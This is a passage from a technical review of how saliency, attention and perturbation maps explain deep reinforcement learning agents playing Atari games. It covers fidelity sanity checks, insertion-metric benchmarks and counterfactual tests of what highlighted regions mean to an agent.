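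In 2021, Guo and colleagues compared perturbation maps of PPO agents with human gaze. According to Beylier and colleagues, the maps gradually became more like human gaze patterns during training, as the agents' performance improved. *A Survey On Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (2024) describes the same trend towards the attention of expert players.

Agreement with human gaze, like agreement with the chess experts, is weak evidence that a map is faithful to the network. A person can also notice a ghost without looking directly at it. Gaze is more useful for measuring how closely an agent's strategy resembles a person's, if other tests have already shown that the map is accurate.

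### Attention as a bottleneck

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, made the selection much stricter. Their network turns the screen into a grid of 27 × 20 positions. Each position i has a key Kᵢ, which the network uses for matching, and a value Vᵢ, which holds the content to pass on. (These values are lists of numbers, not estimates of reward.) A recurrent part of the network, which carries the agent's memory, produces a query q from its state at the previous step. The weight of each position depends on how well its key matches the query:

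Aᵢ = exp(q·Kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·Kⱼ).

The attention layer then returns a weighted sum, Σᵢ AᵢVᵢ. If there were only three positions, with match scores of 4, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so nearly all the content would come from the first position. The agent sends four queries at each step and gets back four such sums, which are its only information about the current image.

A weighted sum alone does not record where its content came from, so the researchers attached a location code to every key and value. A query can match what a position contains, where it lies, or both. In Enduro, one query tracked cars by their appearance, while another attended to a fixed area in front of the player.

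Several patterns recurred across games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the weights swept along corridors that the player could take next. In Breakout, they first spread around the ball and then narrowed to a point on its path. The paddle moved when the ball crossed that point, a pattern Mott and colleagues call a tripwire.

The bottleneck did not reduce overall performance. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human reference score, the agent's median over 57 games was 407%, compared with 285% for a strong network without attention. Results varied widely by game. The attention agent did better in Ms. Pac-Man (443% against 196%) but worse in Breakout (2,284% against 2,964%), and it was barely better than random play in Battle Zone (2% against 152%).

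The queries seem to matter as well as the bottleneck. Two simpler versions of the agent, whose attention did not depend on its memory, scored lower than the full agent in five of the seven games tested. They tied with it in Enduro and beat it in Seaquest, where the version with fixed queries reached 1,436% and the full agent 28%.

### Does a high weight mean that the decision depended on the region?

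Attention weights are part of the computation, which makes it tempting to read them as reasons. There are three problems with doing so.

A position's contribution is its weight multiplied by its content. If one position has a weight of 0.9 and a content of 0, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a content of 50, their contributions are 0 and 5, but a map of the weights would highlight the first position.

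The content also comes from a wider area than the map suggests. Each position in Mott and colleagues' grid draws on about 36 × 36 pixels of the current frame. A memory layer can pass information to neighbouring positions from one step to the next, so a bright spot may hold information about something that is, or was, elsewhere. The later layers can leave this information unused, or use it only to estimate the state value.

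In the first of three tests, Mott and colleagues set every attention weight below a tenth of the highest one to zero and let the agent play 15 times with and without this cut-off. With it, the agent's score was 88% of the original in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pac-Man, 116% in Seaquest and 98% in Space Invaders. They conclude that performance did not degrade, but the uncertainties of 11 to 29 percentage points make the results compatible with either no loss or a moderate one. The test supports the claim that the agent can mostly do without the regions with low weights. It does not show that any given region with a high weight mattered, which would require suppressing the regions with high weights.

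The second test applied the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues to the same agent. In a Ms. Pac-Man frame, the areas where blurring changed the action probabilities matched the weights of one query, and the areas where it changed the state value matched those of another. This is direct evidence that the outputs depended on those areas, though only for that frame.

For the third test, the researchers pasted a fish into Seaquest's images at a time and place where none would appear. The weights moved to the fish, and the agent approached it, fired and turned away. Since the fish existed only in the image, the shot could not destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. Nothing else in the game would explain this behaviour, so the fish must have caused it.

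These tests can show dependence because they change something and measure the result, but each supports a claim only about what it measures. If hiding an object changes a Q-value, that Q-value depended on the object. The agent's choice of action depended on it too only if a different action now has the highest Q-value. Changing the colour of the bricks shows that play over whole games depended on their appearance. Changing the game itself, as Atrey and colleagues did, can test whether the agent responds to an object in the way a person assumes. Raw attention weights, relevance sums and similarity to human gaze involve no such change, so by themselves they only suggest what to test.

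Attention maps can also be uninformative. In the master's thesis *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, George (2021) replaced the recurrent part of Mott and colleagues' agent with a transformer, a network that uses attention to combine information from many time steps. The new agent played well, but George found that its attention maps did not explain its actions well enough and moved on to another design.

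### Saliency masks in training

Recent work has used saliency to train agents as well as to explain them. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from recorded images and actions without rewards. The agents must then perform new tasks, such as making a simulated body walk, without further training. Sun and colleagues say that the encoder, the part of the network that turns images into features, often concentrates on regions unrelated to movement.

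The remedy computes the gradient of the estimated value with respect to each pixel, keeps the highest-ranked pixels and masks the rest. The encoder then trains on both the full and the masked images. For both, its features must let one small network predict the next features and another infer the agent's action. The setting β controls how much the masked images count.

On four tasks with a simulated walking body, the average score depended clearly on β.

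| Weight of the masked images (β) | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 341 |
| 0.2 | 373 |
| 0.5 | 439 |
| 1 | 396 |

Without this extra training for the encoder, the score was 345. Predicting features and actions from full images therefore added nothing on these tasks, and the whole gain came from the masks. In other environments, the full training raised the score from 352 to 485 for a four-legged body but only from 600 to 602 for a running cheetah. These results show that the masks are a useful training signal, at least for some bodies, but not that a mask explains a decision, since a mask could improve training just by hiding distracting background.

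In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) measured how concentrated gradient maps are. They rescaled each map from 0 to 1 and calculated the share of pixels below 0.1, which they call mask sparsity. They compared two networks on Starpilot, a game with small, fast projectiles. Impala, the standard network, passes the whole grid of features to the next layer, while Impoola first averages the features over all positions.

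As the image grew from 64 × 64 to 112 × 112 pixels, the sparsity of Impoola's action maps rose from about 0.72 to 0.82. Impala's action maps stayed about equally diffuse on new levels, and the state-value maps of both networks hardly changed. Across 16 games, Impoola also gained more than Impala from the higher resolution, and Trumpp and colleagues suggest that more focused attention is part of the reason. But they measured sparsity in only one game and did not test whether the focus caused the gain.

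The sparsity figures also depend on image size. At the lower resolution, 28% of 4,096 pixels is about 1,150 highlighted pixels. At the higher resolution, 18% of 12,544 pixels is about 2,260. The highlighted share of the screen fell by more than a third while the number of highlighted pixels nearly doubled, so the selectivity of two maps should be compared by share of the screen rather than pixel count.

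## Testing whether a map reflects the network

Fidelity is the degree to which a saliency map reflects what the network computes. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019), a high-fidelity method gives high scores to features whose removal greatly lowers the network's output and low scores to features whose removal hardly changes it.

A map can be selective without being faithful. For example, a map that highlights one arbitrary pixel is as selective as possible but reveals nothing about the network. The mask sparsity that Trumpp and colleagues measured has the same limit, because it measures how many pixels are dark, not whether the network ignores them. The word "selectivity" can also mislead, because Bach and colleagues used it in their 2015 work on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for what Tomsett and colleagues call fidelity.

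Conserving the total is not enough either. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a useless map that gives every pixel the same score can meet this requirement and others that researchers have proposed, such as changing smoothly with the input.

A map can look plausible without being faithful to the network. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the regions that agents attended to with the pixels that matter for the task, using altered images from five simulated control tasks. The paper's own agent scored an area under the curve of 0.908, and the next best scored 0.862. Like agreement with human gaze, this comparison does not test whether the maps are faithful, because a method that always marked the moving body would score well whatever the network was doing.

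Nobody knows what the correct map for a trained agent looks like, so researchers test fidelity indirectly. They either damage the network and check that the map changes, or alter parts of the image in order of their saliency on the map and measure the network's output.

### Randomising the network layer by layer

Adebayo and colleagues proposed the sanity check for image classifiers in 2018. It destroys what the network has learned, one layer at a time. For a deep Q-network, the steps are:

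1. Make a saliency map of one game state with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and make a new map of the same state.
3. Randomise the first fully connected layer as well, then the third, second and first convolutions, making a new map each time. Layers that are already random stay random, so nothing learned remains at the end.
4. Compare each of the five new maps with the original.

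Researchers usually measure the similarity between two maps in three ways. Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which the maps rank the pixels. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares their brightness, contrast and pattern window by window. The third measure correlates the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of the edges in each small part of a map. All three should fall well below 1 if the map depends on the learned weights.

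A randomised network might produce the same pattern with bright and dark reversed, so Huber and colleagues also compared the original map with an inverted copy of each new map and kept the higher similarity. To calibrate the measures for their benchmark, they compared 100 pairs of random maps. The average similarities were all below 0.04.

Failing the check is strong evidence against a method, but passing it proves little. For example, a method could highlight a random pixel, using the network's weights to seed the random-number generator. It would pass because its maps would change whenever the weights did, but the maps would be meaningless. Huber and colleagues therefore use sanity checks to find methods that do not work at all, not to rank the others.

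### The result for the argmax rule

In 2021, Huber and colleagues used 1,000 states from Ms. Pac-Man to test whether maps made with the argmax rule reflect the network. The rule follows the largest contributor through the convolutional layers. The maps depended on the learned weights but did not reflect the fully connected layers well enough, and the researchers concluded that the maps do not discriminate between actions. Earlier tests by other groups had shown the same trend.

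The fully connected layers turn the features that the convolutions detect into a Q-value for each action. A saliency map that hardly depends on these layers is seriously limited, because it shows where the network detects strong features but not how those features count for or against a particular action.

The z+-rule, which the method uses in the fully connected layers, is a likely explanation. It divides relevance in proportion to weight times activation, and the activations are the same whichever action the map explains. For example, a ghost might have an activation of 9 and a dot an activation of 1. If the Q-value for moving left came entirely from a hidden unit that gives the ghost a weight of 1 and the dot a weight of 2, they would contribute 9 and 2, and the ghost would receive 82% of the relevance. If the Q-value for moving right came entirely from a second unit with weights of 2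 and 1, they would contribute 18 and 1, and the ghost would receive 95%. Both maps would mainly mark the ghost, although the two units weight the objects in opposite ways. The later argmax steps would start from nearly the same coarse map for both actions.

The result weakens the researchers' earlier interpretation of a Ms. Pac-Man map, that the detail near the player showed the agent would probably move right. A map for moving left might have shown much the same detail. Comparing the maps for two actions in the same state would test this. Huber and colleagues add that maps that do distinguish between outputs often have other drawbacks, such as noise or leaving out some layers.

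The structural similarity (SSIM) of the maps stayed fairly high even as more layers became random. Huber and colleagues attribute this to the many pixels that have a score of zero in both maps. SSIM compares the maps window by window, and a window that is blank in both gets a similarity of 1. If 70% of the windows are blank in both maps and the rest have a similarity of 0, the average is 0.7, even though the highlighted parts are completely different.

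Selective maps will often have this problem, because two maps that are mostly blank share many blank windows by chance. Calibrating the measure with ordinary random maps would not reveal the problem, since those maps have scores everywhere. Pairs of random maps with as many blank pixels as the real maps would give a fairer baseline.

### Five perturbation methods

Huber and colleagues applied the sanity check to five perturbation methods in a benchmark whose final version appeared in 2022. They believed it was the first such test of different perturbation methods for any kind of model. They trained deep Q-networks on two games that such agents play very well, Breakout and Space Invaders, and two that they play badly, Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite. They then tested 1,000 states from each game.

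Two of the methods were the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues and SARFA, which compares the chosen action with its alternatives. The other three came from image classification:

- Occlusion is the sliding square of Zeiler and Fergus, scored here by the fall in the chosen action's Q-value.
- RISE covers the image with many random masks. A pixel's score is the average Q-value over the masks, with more weight for masks that leave the pixel visible.
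- LIME divides the image into segments of similar pixels, deletes different combinations of segments, and fits a simple model that predicts the Q-value from the segments still present. The model's weights become the scores. The researchers used three algorithms for dividing the image, called Felzenszwalb, Quickshift and SLIC.

Most of the methods clearly depended on the learned weights, about as much as the best gradient and relevance methods in earlier studies. LIME's maps were highly similar on the edge-based measure, but this was probably an artefact, because all LIME maps of a state use the same segments and the borders between them stay in place even when the scores change. The other two measures did not show this problem.

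The blurring method had a more serious fault. Its maps changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference, but scoring only the chosen action fixed the problem.

The arithmetic suggests why. Blurring a spot changes the 512 values in the last hidden layer by some amount, written Δh. The change in the output for action a is wₐ·Δh, where wₐ stands for that action's weights. The original method scores the spot by

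½ Σₐ (wₐ·Δh)², summed over all actions.

If the weights are random with mean zero, the expected value of this sum is proportional to the squared length of Δh. Spots that greatly disturb the hidden layer therefore tend to stay bright whatever the output weights are. The score for a single action depends on whether Δh lines up with that action's weights, so new weights change which spots are bright. Huber and colleagues similarly suggest that the original formula measures a general disturbance of the outputs. They present the result as the first computational evidence for Puri and colleagues' criticism of maps that count all actions.

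### Are gradient maps of agents just edge detectors?

The 2018 sanity checks raised doubts about guided backpropagation, a gradient method that passes only positive signals backwards through the network. Its maps for image classifiers changed little when the classifiers' weights were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues compared the method to an edge detector, which marks the outlines in an image without using a network.

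In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) argued that this criticism does not seem to apply to agents. They tried six gradient-based methods, two of them new, on several agents playing Breakout and Seaquest. Guided backpropagation gave the steadiest maps and marked the most features, while the plain gradient was very noisy.

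The maps helped the researchers find programming errors. One Seaquest agent scored more than 3,000 points, about as many as a similar published agent, so its score gave no reason for suspicion. But guided backpropagation showed strong, chaotic gradients in the value stream. The researchers found two mistakes there: a wrongly connected layer and a fault in the step that merged the value and advantage streams. This is good evidence that the maps depended on the network in some way, because an edge detector could not have located a fault in one stream.

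The evidence against the edge-detector explanation has other weaknesses. Rosynski and colleagues judged the maps by eye instead of randomising the layers and measuring how the maps changed. The objects that matter in an Atari game are usually small shapes on a plain background, so an edge detector would also mark the ball, the paddle and the fish. One of their new methods highlighted recognisable features after 325 episodes, before learning was visible in the score. Without a map from an untrained network to compare, it is hard to tell how much of that highlighting came from learning.

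The study also looked for a link between the maps and the chosen action. Grad-CAM computes a map for one output, so the researchers expected it to emphasise a fish that the agent was about to attack or avoid. They found no visible link. Computing a map from one action's output therefore does not ensure that the map is specific to that action.

### Uncovering the highest-ranked pixels first

The insertion metric tests a saliency map's ranking of the pixels. It starts with an image in which every pixel is black or random noise, then restores the original pixels in order of saliency score, highest first. If the map is faithful, the first few pixels should bring back much of the network's output.

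In an invented example, the Q-value of the original image is 8, and two maps rank its pixels differently.

| Share of the image uncovered | Q-value with map A | Q-value with map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 6 | 1 |
| 50% | 7 | 2 |
| 75% | 8 | 5 |
| 100% | 8 | 8 |

Each map's score is the area under the curve of the Q-value against the share uncovered. As a fraction of the original Q-value, the area is 0.78 for map A and 0.38 for map B, so map A has the better ranking.

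The deletion metric starts with the original image and removes the highest-ranked pixels first. *Explaining Neural Networks Using Attentive Knowledge Distillation* advises against using it alone, because an accurate region and a completely wrong one can receive the same score. Huber and colleagues left it out because they considered it too similar to the perturbation methods they were testing, which also remove parts of the image to make their maps.

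Their version of the insertion metric uncovers 84 pixels, about 1.2% of the image, at each step. They measured the Q-value of the action that the map explains, which mostly reflects the state value. They separately measured an estimate of the action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the average Q-value of all the actions.

They divided each Q-value by that of the original image to keep a few states with very high Q-values from dominating the average, but left the advantage unchanged. They also tried rescaling every curve to start at 0 and end at 1, but this made the results far more erratic. The agents sometimes valued a black or random image more highly than the real one, and the rescaling then turned the curve upside down.

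The researchers searched 4,918 combinations of settings and chose those that scored best for each method on the insertion metric, within a limit of about three seconds per map. The comparison therefore shows each method near its best within that time, but the metric was not an independent test. The time limit also lowered some methods' scores considerably. Occlusion's combined score in the search was 6.76 with single-pixel patches, which took 11 seconds per map, but 2.33 with the two-pixel patches that the researchers used.

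### Results of the benchmark

The table gives the results for images that start out black. Each entry is the average area under the curve over 1,000 states, followed by the standard deviation. The LIME column gives the results for whichever of the three versions scored highest, and the last column gives the results for maps made of random numbers.

| Output and game | Occlusion | Blurring | SARFA | Best LIME | Random map |
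|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, Ms. Pac-Man | 3.08 ± 3.2 | 0.66 ± 0.8 | 0.83 ± 1.8 | 2.83 ± 5.3 | 0.53 ± 0.8 |
| Q-value, Breakout | 3.16 ± 4.2 | 3.04 ± 4.2 | 1.97 ± 2.0 | 7.48 ± 9.6 | 2.13 ± 3.1 |
| Q-value, Frostbite | 5.65 ± 3.1 | 0.58 ± 0.2 | 1.53 ± 1.6 | 5.12 ± 4.1 | 0.51 ± 0.4 |
| Q-value, Space Invaders | 1.01 ± 0.2 | 0.73 ± 0.1 | 0.74 ± 0.2 | 1.11 ± 0.3 | 0.56 ± 0.1 |
| Advantage, Ms. Pac-Man | 1.23 ± 1.6 | 0.15 ± 0.3 | 1.70 ± 0.8 | 0.94 ± 0.5 | 0.06 ± 0.3 |
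| Advantage, Breakout | 0.02 ± 0.5 | 0.19 ± 0.6 | 0.53 ± 1.1 | 0.71 ± 1.4 | 0.07 ± 0.2 |
| Advantage, Frostbite | 0.59 ± 0.9 | 0.20 ± 0.2 | 1.22 ± 0.9 | 0.28 ± 0.4 | 0.16 ± 0.2 |
| Advantage, Space Invaders | 0.28 ± 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.3 | 0.59 ± 0.4 | 0.29 ± 0.2 | 0.13 ± 0.2 |

SARFA had the highest score for the advantage in every game except Breakout, where one version of LIME did better. This supports the claim that SARFA is action-specific, since both SARFA and the advantage discard changes that affect all actions equally. Occlusion scored best for the Q-value in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite and close to the best in Space Invaders. A method can do well on one output and badly on the other. In Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA scored highest for the advantage but little better than a random map for the Q-value.

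Some of the Q-value scores are well above 1, although every curve ends at 1. In Frostbite, the partly uncovered images must often have had a much higher Q-value than the real screen. A map can produce such scores without being faulty. Occlusion ranks features that raise the Q-value above those that lower it, so in a game like Pac-Man, the agent might see dots but no ghosts halfway through the test. A high score would then mean that the map separated these two kinds of features, not that the original output returned quickly. The blurring method squares the changes it measures, so it doesn't distinguish increases from decreases, which may partly explain its low scores.

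The results vary widely between states, with standard deviations often as large as the averages. A method with a good average can therefore still produce poor maps in many states.

### When random maps win

Starting from random noise instead of black changed the results. When the researchers measured the advantage, the random maps beat all the methods in Frostbite (0.40 versus 0.38 for the best method) and Space Invaders (0.89 versus 0.87).

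These gaps are too small to show that random maps are better. It is more reasonable to conclude that this test could not distinguish the best methods from chance. Over 1,000 states, the average is uncertain by at least 0.04 in Frostbite, where the standard deviation is 1.2, and by at least 0.13 in Space Invaders, where the standard deviation is 4.2.

The researchers suspected that the cause was how the methods altered the image. In the main comparison, occlusion and SARFA had both used black. In an additional experiment, occlusion used grey squares and SARFA used blurred circles. The effect was clear in the results for Ms. Pac-Man.

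| Map | Output | Test starting from black | Test starting from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | Q-value | 3.08 ± 3.2 | 0.54 ± 1.3 |
| Occlusion with grey squares | Q-value | 0.32 ± 0.2 | 2.98 ± 3.5 |
| Random map | Q-value | 0.53 ± 0.8 | 0.85 ± 1.5 |
| SARFA with black circles | Advantage | 1.70 ± 0.8 | −0.74 ± 1.3 |
| SARFA with blurred circles | Advantage | 0.23 ± 0.4 | 1.12 ± 1.0 |
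| Random map | Advantage | 0.06 ± 0.3 | −0.22 ± 1.0 |

Changing the colour of the squares moved occlusion from far above the random map to below it, or from below it to far above, depending on the test. Grey may suit the noise test because the random values average to a medium grey. With the new settings, both methods also beat the random maps for the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders.

A perturbation map shows how sensitive the agent is to one kind of change. A map made with black squares shows what happens when things turn black, which in most Atari games nearly makes them vanish. According to Huber and colleagues, users of these methods have to decide which kind of change is meaningful for their purpose. RISE came closest to working in all the tests, but it did considerably worse than occlusion or SARFA when their settings suited the test.

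### How reliable are the metrics?

Tomsett and colleagues had already shown that such scores can depend on the details of the test. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and compared four saliency methods on 10,000 test images. They also included an edge detector, which does not use the network.

One metric replaces an image's pixels, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and measures how far the classifier's output falls. With the same network and maps, the gradient multiplied by the input scored best when the replacement was the average colour of the image collection, but SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, scored best when the replacement was a random colour.

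When the order is reversed and the least important pixels are replaced first, a faithful map should keep the output stable for a long time. The edge detector was among the best methods on this test of fidelity, even though it ignores the network. It gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas removes little that the classifier needs.

The ranking of the methods also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured the agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which did consistently badly on that test. A method that does better on average over thousands of images may still give a worse map of a particular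 image.

The study used one network and one collection of images. Tomsett and colleagues say it shows that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. They advise researchers to use several metrics and to look for the reasons when the results disagree.

Huber and colleagues followed this advice by testing two starting images and two outputs. Their results confirmed the problem for agents and showed that the best method also depends on whether the metric measures the Q-value or the advantage. They acknowledge that other versions of the metric might give different results again. Comparing versions does not show which one is right.

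Researchers could check the metrics themselves on a network whose correct explanation is known. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) takes this approach, comparing the metrics' scores with the true fidelity of the explanations. Huber and colleagues doubt that this can easily be done for agents, because there is no ready-made set of labelled images to modify and it is unclear how an agent's long-term decisions should respond to an artificial feature. The agents that Greydanus and colleagues trained with hint pixels come close to having a known explanation, since the researchers knew which pixels gave away the best move. But they did not know how much those agents also relied on the ball or the paddle.

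### Scoring a mostly blank map

The benchmark covered only methods that work without access to the network's internals, so it did not include the argmax rule. The rule's maps have undergone a sanity check but not this insertion test, and the benchmark cannot show whether they are more or less faithful than those of SARFA or occlusion.

Adding the argmax rule to the benchmark would also be difficult because the insertion metric needs an order for all 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, and a selective map gives many of them the same score of zero. If a map highlights 10% of the image, it determines only about the first 8 of the 84 steps. The simple filter that keeps the 42 highest scores would not fill the first step. Much of the final score would then depend on an arbitrary ordering of the zero-score pixels.

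A fairer test of a selective map would stop uncovering pixels once all the highlighted ones were visible. Researchers could then compare the network's output with its output after uncovering the same number of pixels, either the top-ranked ones from the full z+-rule map or random ones. This would show whether the argmax rule keeps the pixels that matter most.

### Recent checks on agents

The attention trajectories of Beylier and colleagues also serve as a rough sanity check. The scores changed during training although the inputs stayed the same, whereas an edge detector's scores would not have changed. The maps therefore depend on the network, but this does not show that they reflect its fully connected layers well. The LRP rule used for the Atari agents is equivalent to the z+-rule, which may be the source of the argmax rule's weakness.

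Gradient and perturbation methods reproduced the main findings, which makes an error specific to LRP less likely. However, the methods could still agree if they share a bias.

Other researchers measure fidelity by the agent's score in the game instead of by a single output. Cheng and colleagues describe this as the common approach in explainable reinforcement learning. Researchers remove the features that an explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent performs much worse. They can also remove the features marked as unimportant, which should make little difference.

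Measuring the agent's score after removing features from the image tests what people usually care about, and it avoids the choice between the Q-value and the advantage. But the effects of an altered image build up over an episode. One wrong move leads to states the agent would not otherwise have reached, so a large drop in the score may come from a single early mistake. The result also depends on what replaces the removed features. An agent that has never seen a grey square on the screen may play badly because the image is unfamiliar, even if the square covers nothing important.

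## Testing what a highlighted region means to the agent

Fidelity tests check whether certain pixels changed the network's output. People who study saliency maps often want to claim something else, such as that the agent has learned to aim the ball at a tunnel. Even a perfectly faithful map of one frame cannot establish this, because the claim is about what the agent has learned and what it would do in other situations.

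*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to infer the strategy of an agent playing Breakout. At first, nearly all the relevance lay on the ball. Later, some of it lay on the leftmost column of bricks, where the agent was opening a tunnel. Once the ball was moving through the tunnel, relevance lingered above the bricks, which according to the paper "clearly reveals the agent's strategy".

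When a heatmap highlights a tunnel through the bricks on the left, the agent might recognise tunnels wherever they appear, or it might only have learned that hitting the left column earns many points. The gap in the bricks might also just raise its forecast of the score. All three explanations fit the same heatmap, but they differ in what the agent would do if the tunnel were on the right.

### A survey of 46 claims

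Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about an agent's behaviour. These 11 papers contained 46 such claims, of which 21 relied on gradient maps, 11 on perturbation maps, 9 on attention maps and 5 on object maps.

All 46 claims equated the bright areas with the agent's focus. Forty (87%) also included a proposed explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three (7%) came with additional evidence.

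Two of those three claims came from a 2019 paper by Annasamy and Sycara. They suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra dot beside a route it had followed in training. The agent did not eat the dot. In Space Invaders, they inverted the triangular formation of aliens, and the agent kept shooting from the left. The third claim was that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. Rupprecht and colleagues watched the agent play and found that it usually died by suffocating.

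The 7% may understate how often researchers ran experiments, because the list of claims omits the hint pixels that Greydanus and colleagues used to control what their agents could learn. The figure is still low, and some of the claims would be hard to test. One claim was that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could show that the agent had not made this mistake.

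### Changing the game instead of the picture

An Atari game keeps a state in memory, such as the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks in Breakout, and draws the agent's input image from it. Blurring or masking part of the image doesn't change that state, so the result may be an image the game could never draw, such as a Breakout screen with a smudge for a ball. Atrey and colleagues argue that the network's response to such an image may not be meaningful, because it was not trained on images like that.

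Changing the game's state avoids this problem. If a researcher moves the ball in the game's memory, the game draws a new picture with a sharp ball in a different place. Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which researchers can change the state directly.

A change of state can still alter too much. Moving the player, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy, so a researcher could not tell which difference mattered. Atrey and colleagues recommend changes that preserve the concept under test, such as reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry.

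They also propose a template for turning an impression from a map into a claim that an experiment could refute:

*concept X* is salient ⇒ the agent has learned *representation R*, resulting in *behaviour B*.

In the tunnel example, the salient bricks are taken as evidence that the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and so moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. If so, the agent should respond in much the same way to a tunnel elsewhere in the wall, since the network's weights no longer change after training.

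### Moving the tunnel

Atrey and colleagues trained agents for Breakout and Amidar with A2C. They made gradient, blurring and object maps, and measured an object's saliency as the average score inside a box around it.

In the first experiment, they started from a Breakout frame with a highlighted tunnel and shifted the bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so the tunnel's distance from it might have explained the difference. They also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original saliency pattern still did not return. The highlighting depended partly on the tunnel's position.

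This counts against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but it may still have learned to aim at tunnels in one part of the wall. The fully connected layers have separate weights for each position, so a skill learned on one side need not work on the other. The experiment also measured only saliency, so it did not show whether the agent would have sent the ball into the relocated tunnel.

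### Changing the displayed score

The second experiment concerned Amidar, where the saliency maps often highlighted the score display as brightly as the player. The agent may have used the score to tell how far it had progressed and which way to go next. This could work because the game is deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same result.

The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 runs. They then correlated the change in reward with the change in the saliency of the score display, both relative to ordinary play.

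| Manipulation | Displayed score | Correlation, object maps | Correlation, blurring maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | Returns to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Random | Jumps to a number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Fixed | Stays at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Decremented | Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 |

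The reward changed under all four manipulations, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency pattern on the display changed little. Atrey and colleagues therefore conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour.

The paper wrongly describes all but one of the object-map correlations as insignificant. Its results table shows the opposite, with only the fixed score failing to reach significance (p = 0.20). The correlations are still weak, and even the largest, 0.274, accounts for only about 8% of the variation. Some of that correlation may come from how the researchers handled early deaths. After a death, they set the saliency to zero and held the reward at its last value, so both measures departed from their usual values in play at the same time.

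The experiment also supports the maps in one respect. The map highlighted the score display, and changing the display affected how the agent played, so the agent depended on it. An accurate map should keep marking a display that the agent keeps using, whatever number it shows. Atrey and colleagues propose that saliency that remains stable after a change of state is stronger evidence for a learned representation. By that standard, the result favours the hypothesis about the score. The map could not show how the agent used the number or how badly a wrong one would affect its play.

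Changing the state can still produce images that are unfamiliar to the agent. In the decremented-score test, the game draws every digit properly, but a score that counts down from 3,000 never occurs in normal play.

### Nearby enemies

In the third experiment, the researchers tested their impression that enemies in Amidar looked brighter when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, they correlated each of the five enemies' saliency with its distance from the player, measured as horizontal plus vertical distance. A negative correlation means that nearer enemies were brighter. The researchers then moved salient enemies closer or farther away and repeated the analysis.

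| Type of map | Correlations in ordinary play | Correlations after moving enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Object | −0.275 to 0.119 | −0.063 to 0.039 |
| Blurring | −0.320 to −0.191 | −0.126 to 0.132 |
| Gradient | −0.145 to −0.055 | 0 |

(The range for object maps in ordinary play leaves out one published value, −0.298, which is probably a misprint for −0.030. With 1,000 frames, a correlation of −0.298 could not have the published p-value of 0.35.)

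In the blurring maps, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when closer, so the impression had some basis, and Atrey and colleagues go too far in concluding that no type of map showed a correlation. But the relationship nearly vanished when the researchers moved the enemies, which suggests that closeness did not cause the brightness. Enemies may tend to be close in parts of the maze where they are bright for another reason.

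The agent may still avoid enemies despite this result. It might track all of them equally at any distance, or it might respond to an enemy's distance along the lines of the maze, which can be much longer than the measured distance.

### How far the findings reach

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it. A map can suggest a hypothesis, which researchers then have to test with other evidence. In Amidar, for example, few people would have thought to change the score display if they hadn't first seen it highlighted.

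Atrey and colleagues studied two games, one training algorithm and three types of map, but did not test LRP or the argmax rule. They call their choice of agent arbitrary and present the testing method as their main contribution. Their examples show that a bright region does not by itself establish what an agent has learned, but not how often such interpretations are wrong or whether some maps are less misleading than others. The method is also poorly suited to repeated changes when the agent has memory.

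Selective maps make untested interpretations more tempting because they leave the reader fewer explanations to consider. A map that marks only the tunnel suggests one explanation, while one that marks the ball, the paddle, the score and half the bricks suggests several. The reader may feel more certain of the single explanation even though the evidence for it is no stronger.

Selection can also keep researchers from forming a useful hypothesis. If a selective map of Amidar had kept the player and dropped the score display, it would have given them no reason to manipulate the score. It therefore makes sense to look at the full map alongside the selective one when looking for hypotheses.

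### The other paddle in Pong

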